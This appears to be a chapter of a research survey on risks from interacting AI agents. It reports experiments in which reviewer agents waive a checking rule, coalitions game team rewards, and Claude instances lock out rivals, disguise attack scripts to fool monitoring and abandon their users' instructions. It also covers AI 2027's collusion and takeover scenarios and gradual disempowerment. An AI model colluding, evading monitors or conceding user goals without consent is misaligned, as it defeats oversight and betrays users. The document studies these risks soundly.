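Cahyono ran the task with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time. He then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
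|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance cost 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each acceptance cost 10 points, and an audit message named the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaced one of the pair, rewards continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
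| A new agent replaced one of the pair, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lost their memory, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never accepted each other's work, so the agents needed the reward to form the habit but not to continue it. Even announcing that rewards had ended made little difference to two of the three models. Acceptance fell for GPT-6-Luna, but inconsistently from pair to pair. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement were no quicker to stop than the others.

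The table's zeros for pairs in which one agent was replaced are misleading, because they count only rounds in which both agents accepted. With rewards stopped, the new agent always rejected, but the old agent still accepted the new agent's work 73 per cent of the time for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini.

When the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Within five rounds, the habit had returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs formed the habit so quickly that keeping an old agent made no difference. The habit also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

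The Q-learning programs coped badly with new partners because each had learned to respond to one particular rival. Cahyono's agents had learned that a summary is enough evidence, a lesson they could apply to any partner.

The habit disappeared in every pair when both agents lost their whole memory, but deleting only part of it was much less reliable. Cahyono separately removed the past conversations, the agents' private notes and the reasons they had received with each verdict. Removing the conversations ended the habit in GPT-6-Luna and reduced its rate to 45 per cent in Gemini, but had no effect on DeepSeek. In the other six combinations of model and deleted material, the habit continued at rates between 26 and 100 per cent.

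**Repairing the cause.** Finally, Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made Bob's work faulty. Agents that had been waiving the rule immediately began to read the logs, without anyone having to catch an agent breaking the rule first. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none of 135 when the agents had lost their memory.

This was the only test with deliberately faulty work. The other tests show that agents kept breaking the checking rule, but not how much bad work they let through.

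Before dismissing one of two AI reviewers, managers should find out whether the reviewers can actually comply with the rule. Dismissal may achieve little if the rule remains impossible to follow and the other reviewer keeps its records. The cause of the habit will often be harder to find in an institution than in an experiment built around it. The habit may also be weaker in practice, because Cahyono tested one kind of task, kept the agents' full history available to them, and studied only pairs that had formed the habit within ten rounds.

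### A subgroup that works against its team

Alice and Bob's misconduct is easy to count because they break a clear rule, but it is harder to tell when a few members of a larger team are working for themselves. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, first released in February 2026) presents a way to measure this, using simulations of hospital departments scheduling patients, engineers dividing up software tasks, and colleagues arranging meetings. Each team is supposed to maximise a joint score, and each agent receives credit for part of it.

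The method rests on regret, which is the extra credit an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice:

regret = best credit available to the agent − credit it actually earned

The coalition's advantage is then the difference between the two groups' average regret:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two agents in a team of six form a coalition. If each of them could have earned 1 more point and each of the other four could have earned 4 more, the coalition's advantage is 3. A positive advantage means the coalition did better under the arrangement than its teammates did. The researchers measured the harm to the team separately, as the gap between the joint score and the best possible one. They also had a language model read the agents' messages and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5.

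Nakamura and colleagues then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they should collude, and compared 19 models with and without it. The channel raised the collusion rating of the messages by 0.51 points on average. It did not reliably raise the coalition's advantage, which changed by an average of 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain, about what chance would produce. The agents planned to collude but then often chose other actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

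GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. A larger test of this model compared 50 runs with the private channel to 50 without it, and the channel increased the coalition's advantage by 2.18 on average. But the researchers had picked the model because it had already shown a large effect. The channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, so secrecy may not have been the cause.

When the researchers instructed a coalition to pursue its own reward, its success in the hospital depended heavily on its members. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage, and they could do so without lowering the hospital's overall score. An institution that checks only its AI team's overall performance could therefore miss a subgroup that is taking the best work or resources for itself. If it reads only the agents' messages, it could raise the alarm over plans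 they never carry out.

The measurement would be difficult in real institutions because the auditor must know which agents belong to the coalition and calculate what each agent could have earned with a different choice. A simulated hospital makes this possible because it has an exact scoring formula, which real hospitals lack.

### Do models feel solidarity?

Song told Kahn that her team does not know why models protect one another. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns copied from human writing, and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. The researchers also suggested "something resembling AI solidarity", according to Fortune (2026).

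If models were loyal to AI systems in particular, they should protect an AI more readily than a person in the same position. Song's team had not yet tested this when she spoke to Kahn. In later tests, four models evaluated a colleague who was either an AI facing shutdown or a human employee facing dismissal. The models broke the rules about equally often for both. This fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague better than it fits solidarity among machines. That reluctance would still be a problem for an audit, because the auditor would be unreliable about people as well.

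Role-play is harder to rule out. A fictional company and a file about a trusted partner may encourage a model to act like a loyal colleague, and models did protect trusted partners more often. But a real disposition to protect other models could produce the same pattern. The distinction also matters less once a model has access to real servers, because it could disable a real shutdown mechanism even while role-playing.

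A familiar style can explain why models prefer AI-written product descriptions, but not why they copy another model's weights. Obedience to the prompt does not explain the copying either, because it went against the models' instructions. Obedience also does not explain most of what happened in Cahyono's task. When he removed the instruction to maximise reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt and announced that rewards had ended, pairs still accepted each other's work 59 per cent of the time.

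Loyalty to a partner is no better an explanation for these results. In another test, Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that a new agent with no memory of their earlier work had replaced their partner. They accepted the newcomer's work 73 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as agents that had not been told this. None of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the replacement.

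Models respond to group labels. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it and the other participants belonged to.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
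|---|---|---|
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed other AI systems more often than they followed humans, but membership of a meaningless colour group made more than twice as much difference (last row). The models therefore seem to be responding to being told that they belong to a group, rather than showing solidarity with AI in particular. Most of these effects disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering.

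Soffer and colleagues added one participant who gave the correct answer. In people, a single dissenter greatly reduces conformity. But when the dissenter was labelled as a member of the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent when nobody dissented. Adding one outside model to a panel of similar AI reviewers could therefore make the panel's errors harder to correct, at least if the reviewers know which model is the outsider and answer without reasoning first.

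## Rival agents that settle at their users' expense

When sellers agree on prices, their owners usually share the gain, but agents with conflicting instructions may reach a compromise that leaves some of their own users without what they asked for. Anthropic studied such a conflict in the experiment described earlier, in which three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language.

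### Three agents and one program

In a test based on something it had seen in real use, Anthropic gave three Claude instances their own computers and told them to convert a Python program on a fourth machine into Rust, Go and TypeScript respectively. The agents had four hours, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of several Claude models.

With every model, the agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They locked accounts, stopped rival programs and disguised their own work. An agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. An agent running on Opus 4.8 named an attack script after a harmless system monitor.

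Some episodes ended by force, with one agent locking the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some Mythos 5 episodes, one instance won by force, then gave the others their access back and negotiated.

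### When a truce serves the users

After many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This serves all the users, who lose some time but learn that their instructions conflict and can decide what to do. A continued fight would have left them with a program that three agents kept overwriting.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a tournament to see which language made the program run best. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the program over to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and warned in one of its notes against being seen as "metric shopping".

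A user might have asked for TypeScript because their staff already know it, and a speed test would not measure that. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement but needs the client's consent to accept it, and a similar standard seems right for agents. A truce serves the users if it stops the damage and leaves the decision to them. But an agent that, without permission, gives up something its user wanted has betrayed that user, and hiding the concession makes the betrayal worse.

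By this standard the tournaments were a mild betrayal. The losing agents had no authority to concede, but a user who noticed could have the work redone. If all three users worked for one company, the company might have welcomed the result. The three agents were copies of one model, which may have made them unusually ready to accept one another's proposals. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether agents from competing companies would settle as easily.

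### The bargain in AI 2027

The best-known story of rival AI systems settling at their users' expense is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In this ending, the United States and China each rely on a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, and both systems have goals their makers never intended. After an arms race, the governments sign what looks like a peace treaty, negotiated with the help of their AI systems, but the systems have made a deal with each other. They build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits both systems' goals and later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to make room for its expanding robot economy.

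This is a scenario, which its writers produced by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It describes one way such a bargain could happen, but is not evidence that one is likely.

The group has revised its forecasts several times. It had considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, though not the midpoint of its estimates. A later update put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, then brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

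The scenario also had China merging its AI projects and making computing power a priority by mid-2026, but the August update found no sign of this. This miss matters more for the bargain because two systems have a reason to settle only if neither can easily defeat the other. If one country's AI pulled far ahead, it might not need a deal.

Kokotajlo also admits a flaw in the other ending, where the American system, Agent-4, lets people shut it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes what might happen if it resisted. Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies itself with the Chinese system Deep-2, and spreads to more than a dozen other countries. The two then contact Elara-3, which, unlike Agent-4, pursues American aims, and threaten war unless it agrees to divide outer space. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25,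 and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 for the United States and its allies, while people keep the Earth.

Elara-3 reports the whole offer to the White House, which accepts it. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell the governments they work with about an arms treaty but not about the division of space, and China's government is later overthrown. Only Elara-3 leaves the decision to the people it serves, so the scenario contains both kinds of truce.

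Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed.

### What people could get from a deal

Even systems that want different things may prefer a deal to a fight, because fighting is wasteful. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a conflict between people and AI systems, adapting an example from Christopher Blattman's book on the causes of war. The same reasoning applies to a conflict between two AI systems.

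Suppose the systems contest resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a fight would destroy 20. The winner takes the remaining 80, so each expects 40. If they make a deal that leaves people a share h, each system gets

(100 − h) / 2,

which is more than 40 as long as h is less than 20. A deal that leaves people 10 therefore gives each system 45, and both prefer it to fighting.

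But so far the systems have no reason to give people a share, because they get 50 each by leaving people out. People can claim a share only if the systems lose something by leaving them out, for example because people run the power stations and chip factories. Suppose people who are left out withhold work or supplies worth 15.

| Outcome | Each AI system gets | People get | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
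| The systems fight | 40 on average | 0 | 20 |
| They make a deal without people, who can withhold nothing | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| They make a deal without people, who withhold 15 | 42.5 | 0 | 15 |
| They make a deal that leaves people 10 | 45 | 10 | 0 |

The systems now do better by leaving people 10, and would still do better by leaving them any share below 15. If machines took over the power stations and factories, people would lose this claim even if the systems were no more hostile than before.

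People might also take sides. If their support raised one system's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 75 per cent, that system would expect 60 instead of 40. It could then abandon an even split with its rival, give people less than 10 for their help, and still expect more than 50. The rival would have a reason to offer people more. Rivalry between AI systems can therefore help people, but only if their support affects who wins.

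The terms of a settlement also depend on how much each side fears a war. In the 2026 scenario, Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, yet they get three quarters of space. They can demand so much because people, and Elara-3 on their behalf, are much less willing to risk a war. The writers chose the exact shares by judgement rather than calculating them.

### Whether the deal would hold

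The arithmetic assumes that both systems can pursue their goals under the same deal, but the goals need not be similar. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about the Earth, so they lose little by giving it up. Two systems that each want everything still have a reason to make a deal, even if they can only be temporary allies, because a certain 50 is better than an even chance of 80. Such a deal would be fragile, since each system would turn on the other once it was strong enough to win alone.

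A harder objection is that an AI system with unusual goals has no obvious reason to prefer another AI system to people as a partner. The experiments on models that protect other models found little sign of special loyalty to AI. If there is no such loyalty, the system would choose its partner based on who has more to offer and whose promises are easier to check.

Each system's best plan is to keep its promise until it can win alone, and the other knows this. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 at first trust each other because neither can seize power by itself. They merge their operations, and hundreds of thousands of instances of both work throughout the same Chinese company.

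AI systems might also be able to check promises in ways that people cannot, for example by running copies of each other to see how they behave. But a copy might recognise the test, as current models sometimes recognise simulations, and behave well only until it ends.

Current agents do not always keep their promises. The losers of Anthropic's tournaments kept theirs, even though that meant giving up the task. But GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the price floor it had proposed for the vending machines as soon as its rivals accepted it. The vending-machine contest is probably the better guide to a bargain between American and Chinese systems, because it involved models from three companies, while the tournaments involved copies of one model. Neither contest had stakes comparable to those of such a bargain.

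If promises are not enough, something has to enforce the deal. In both AI Futures Project scenarios, a jointly built AI does this, much as neighbours who distrust each other might accept a government stronger than either. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers a related idea, in which AI systems gradually come to share one goal. Its author expects this to take an unpredictable amount of time and thinks people may have enough bargaining power to get some of their values included, but is nervous about relying on that.

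A joint successor would be hard to build. The systems would have to make it reliably uphold their agreement, which is the alignment problem that their own makers failed to solve. In the 2026 scenario, the systems are not entirely sure they have succeeded. Each would also have to make sure the other had not hidden something in the design.

The successor also needs hardware. In the scenario, it takes nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and send inspectors into one another's data centres. They then install tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training AI, which lets them restore the connections. The data centres gradually come back online after the first new chips arrive in the spring.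 All of this depends on people's cooperation, which gives them considerable leverage during this period. Most governments cooperate because they believe they are enforcing an arms treaty. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the arrangement is entrenched, and refusing would achieve much less.

The 2026 scenario's author tried endings without such a deal between the AI systems but found problems with each. He does not know whether this reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

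### Drexler's case for preventing collusion

Eric Drexler argues that developers need not create such powerful bargaining partners. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing a large task among many systems. Several compete to propose plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out separate parts of it, and other systems monitor the work. No single system runs the whole project, even if the individual systems are extremely capable.

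Besides making the systems diverse, his design removes other things that help agents collude. The systems can communicate only through a few channels. They also have no memory of earlier tasks, so they cannot build trust or punish a partner that broke a promise. Most importantly, collusion fails under this design unless every system takes part. If ten systems check a plan and nine hide a flaw, the tenth can still report it.

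Drexler thinks developers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve answers. The systems in AI 2027 have almost none of these features. Two systems, each running most of a country's AI research, deal with each other over a long period. Drexler's argument therefore shows that developers could avoid the conditions for the scenario's bargain, but not that the bargain would fail.

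A common reply is that if every system would gain from cooperating, sufficiently intelligent systems will find a way their designers did not foresee. Drexler argues that people have wrongly treated collusion as inevitable and have dismissed using AI to check AI for that reason. He does not claim that collusion is impossible under all conditions. The reply is more convincing for a pair of systems that can study each other freely than for a large group whose members know little about one another.

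The OpenAI incident shows that having many agents offers little protection by itself, since none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board reported it to a human. But most were copies of one model, they could communicate freely, and none had been assigned to expose the others. Most of the safeguards Drexler recommends were missing, so the incident illustrates the risk of omitting them but doesn't show whether they work.

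The more practical problem is that developers have reasons to leave them out. Agents that remember past work and talk freely can be more useful. Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents, for example, specialised and built their own tools. A government in an arms race also controls only its own systems, so it could divide them up as Drexler suggests and still face a rival that had put a single system in charge.

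### Making bargains with people more attractive

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, accept that companies may build powerful AI systems with goals of their own. They propose giving such systems some of the legal rights that companies already have, so that the systems would gain more from dealing with people than from fighting them.

Salib and Goldstein start with a simple game in which people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. For the AI, it means permanently taking power away from people.

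| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | Each side gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

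Salib and Goldstein blame current law for much of this. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to replace it if it uses computing power for its own goals, so the system has reason to resist. Threatening to punish the system would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

A right not to be shut down might help, but not reliably. With it, people could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. The AI will obey rather than attack only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will do better than leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. If people have 5,000 to divide, both conditions can hold, for example if the AI gets 1,500 and people keep 3,500. If they have only 3,999, no division works, because giving the AI even 1,000 leaves people with 2,999.

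The two sides could not simply sign a peace contract either, because if one broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Two AI systems that promise not to attack each other face the same problem.

But courts can enforce small contracts. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their example, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading unless one successfully attacks the other. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

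Future trades count for less if either side is impatient. With the discount factor δ from the pricing example, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. The figures are illustrative, but they show that peace depends on frequent trade and on both sides caring about the distant future. Trading is also the better choice only if each side expects the other to trade, and a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help with this by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

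They acknowledge that their proposal would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from them. They argue that a less powerful AI could gain from hiring people even if it was better than them at everything. It might pay them to maintain its data centres, for example, if its own time was worth more on other tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it would stop protecting people if they used up something the AI was short of, such as energy, and their work was worth less than what they used.

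An AI with property could also spend it on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights, including recording how it uses its computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, because large numbers of cooperating copies could make an attack worthwhile again.

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it does not show what would happen if several rivals had these rights. They would let an AI make contracts with anyone willing, presumably including other AI systems. Courts would then enforce deals between rivals that might otherwise have collapsed, including some that were bad for people. But a system that earned a steady income from trade with people would lose that income if it joined a deal against them. In the earlier bargaining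 example, people could withhold this trade, and that would protect them as long as the trade was worth more to the systems than the resources people kept for themselves.

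## Firms and governments run by competing AI systems

People could also lose control to AI systems that never make a deal with one another. Companies and governments may hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, until people can no longer regain control of those decisions. This could happen even if nobody planned or wanted it. No economy has handed over enough decisions to test the idea, so most of the evidence consists of arguments, scenarios and a few small trials.

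### The production web

The best-known scenario comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls it the production web. It unfolds roughly as follows:

1. Competing software companies sell assistants that study a firm's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
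2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so automation spreads to nearly every industry.
3. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Together, firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can eventually keep going without buying anything from outside the group.
4. One of these firms automates engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who receive generous retirement packages.
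5. Banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies and regulators lose the records they need. The courts offer little help, because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off, and goods are cheap and plentiful.
6. People realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the firms' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so people can't shut them down.
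7. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with different details to show that the details matter little. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. Governments could then stop the firms only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

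Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course. Shutting down one firm would achieve little, because another would take its place.

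The early steps in Critch's story are easier to believe than the later ones. Firms often copy a rival's cheaper methods, but it is less clear why they would stop serving their own shareholders. An aligned AI manager that saw farmland disappearing would warn its board, whose members also depend on farmland for food. In the story, the firms' true objectives are whatever their training happened to produce, so the outcome depends on poor alignment inside each firm as well as on competition.

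Competition could make a small alignment problem worse, however. Suppose a board reviews its AI manager's plans every week, finds that the firm is losing business because of the delay, and switches to one review a year. The manager has done what the board asked, but the board now catches fewer of the manager's mistakes. Every board might prefer that all firms keep the weekly reviews, but a firm that kept them alone would lose business to its competitors.

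### Early trials of AI managers and traders

Some owners are already willing to let AI manage their businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one of the three businesses has risen by 127.7 per cent under AI management, while revenue at another is still 3 per cent below its level at purchase. Three businesses are too few to show that AI manages better than people.

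The best small example of trade between agents is a market that Anthropic held in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100, which posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the employee already had. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

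Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Employees represented by Haiku, the smaller model, did worse than those represented by Opus. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not get clearly better prices.

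The employees barely noticed the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This matters because people can normally discipline a poor supplier by leaving, but they are unlikely to leave if they can't tell they are getting a bad deal. Real customers might find out from reviews or price comparisons, which the employees didn't have. The employees were also volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. The agents traded almost entirely for people. One bought itself 19 ping-pong balls for $3, but only because its owner had told it to choose a gift for itself.

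### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to function. The researchers suspect that the second reason matters more.

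In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. They might still live well while their share of the economy shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

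The change may begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects workers to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants rather than with AI alone. It notes that these teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A company could therefore keep many human employees and still move away from what they care about.

Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could help such a belief last longer. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Articles and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour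 in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows how published text can pass a pattern of behaviour from one company's model to another's.

Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and force. The risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd gives rulers a reason to be careful. AI could take over much of this work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. But rentier states differ widely. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions in place when the money arrives matter a great deal.

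The economy, culture and the state might be expected to keep one another in check, but influence in one can also do damage in the others. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even well-meant repairs can shift the problem elsewhere:

| Repair | What it protects | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The state taxes AI companies and pays people an income | People's spending power | People depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on their taxes |
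| The state controls harmful AI-made culture | People's beliefs and habits | The state gains more power over what citizens hear and say |
| Citizens get more direct power over the state | Democratic control | Whoever shapes public opinion gains more influence over the state |

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison with oil states but concludes that governments should tax AI soon, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Once citizens had lost their economic importance, it would be easier for them to defend an existing tax law than to win a new one.

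*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because AI companies need paying customers, chip factories and a reasonably stable society, and mass unemployment could disrupt all three. Progress might then slow long before people lost control.

### Selection and its speed

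Competition could also change what AI systems are like. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there are different variants, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies adapt existing models, reuse the methods that worked and drop products that don't sell.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that such pressures will probably favour selfish AI systems and may lead to human extinction. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other firms may copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to remove from a firm's daily operations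 will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither tries to survive.

People do much of the selecting, which weakens the argument. Farmers have bred animals to be docile, and developers can likewise favour models that are honest and obedient. But developers can do this only if they can measure those traits, because a model that merely seems honest may sell just as well.

Customers may also select for different traits than developers do. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 in the vending-machine contests, but Opus 4.7 traded better, so a business that cared only about profit would have kept the older model.

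How much selection matters also depends on its speed. Suppose highly automated firms produce 1 per cent of a country's output and everyone else produces 99 per cent. The ratio between the two is 1/99. If it grows by a fraction g every year, then after t years it is

ratio = (1/99) × (1 + g)^t.

The automated firms produce half of all output when the ratio reaches 1, which happens after

t = ln 99 / ln(1 + g) years.

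| Yearly growth relative to the rest | Years to reach 10% of output | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 121 | 232 | 343 |
| 5% | 49 | 94 | 139 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 | 37 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 | 17 |

At 2 per cent, people would have several generations to respond. At 20 per cent, the automated firms would still produce only about 6 per cent of output after ten years, so the change could look minor until fairly late. These figures are illustrative, and a real advantage would not stay constant for decades. It might shrink as the firms ran short of energy or customers, or grow as their software improved.

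The cost of serving people may be too small to give selfish firms much of an advantage. Imagine two equally large groups of firms that earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. The first group reinvests everything. The second pays a tenth of its earnings to human owners and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 9 per cent a year. The second group's share of the total capital would take about 76 years to fall from a half to a third, and by then the group would be about 700 times its original size.

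Waiting for human approval could slow a group's growth much more than paying people would. If it slowed the second group's growth to 5 per cent a year, that group's share would fall to a third in about 15 years, by which time it would only have doubled in size. Selection is therefore more likely to remove human supervision than human income, at least at first.

### Can owners, customers and voters keep control?

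One objection is that people would still own the companies. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls the economic argument unconvincing as stated, because even if people stop earning wages, some will still own capital and earn a significant income from it. A comment on Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* adds that current law does not recognise property rights for AI systems.

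Millidge argues that ownership is not enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly. In his example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The analogy is only partly convincing, because the aristocrats lost to other people, who then owned the factories. Davidson notes that only a small fraction of people would own the capital. The more likely danger may therefore be that a few owners gain power over everyone else. That would be a serious harm, but different from AI systems displacing people altogether.

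Customers and voters might also keep control without understanding how the systems work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control over what it cares about without directly controlling AI. A city can keep its drinking water safe by testing the water, for example, without understanding every pump. But someone has to run the test and be able to act on a bad result. Anthropic's employees had no such test and were as satisfied with the worse deals as with the better ones.

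Voters and their leaders would have a very strong reason to act if the food supply were in danger. Only a few countries host the leading AI companies and chip makers, so an agreement to slow down would need few signatories. Critch's version in which countries compete to relax their rules is therefore more convincing as an explanation of job losses or weak oversight than of the final steps towards extinction. However, each relaxation may look harmless, and governments may recognise the danger only when acting has become very difficult.

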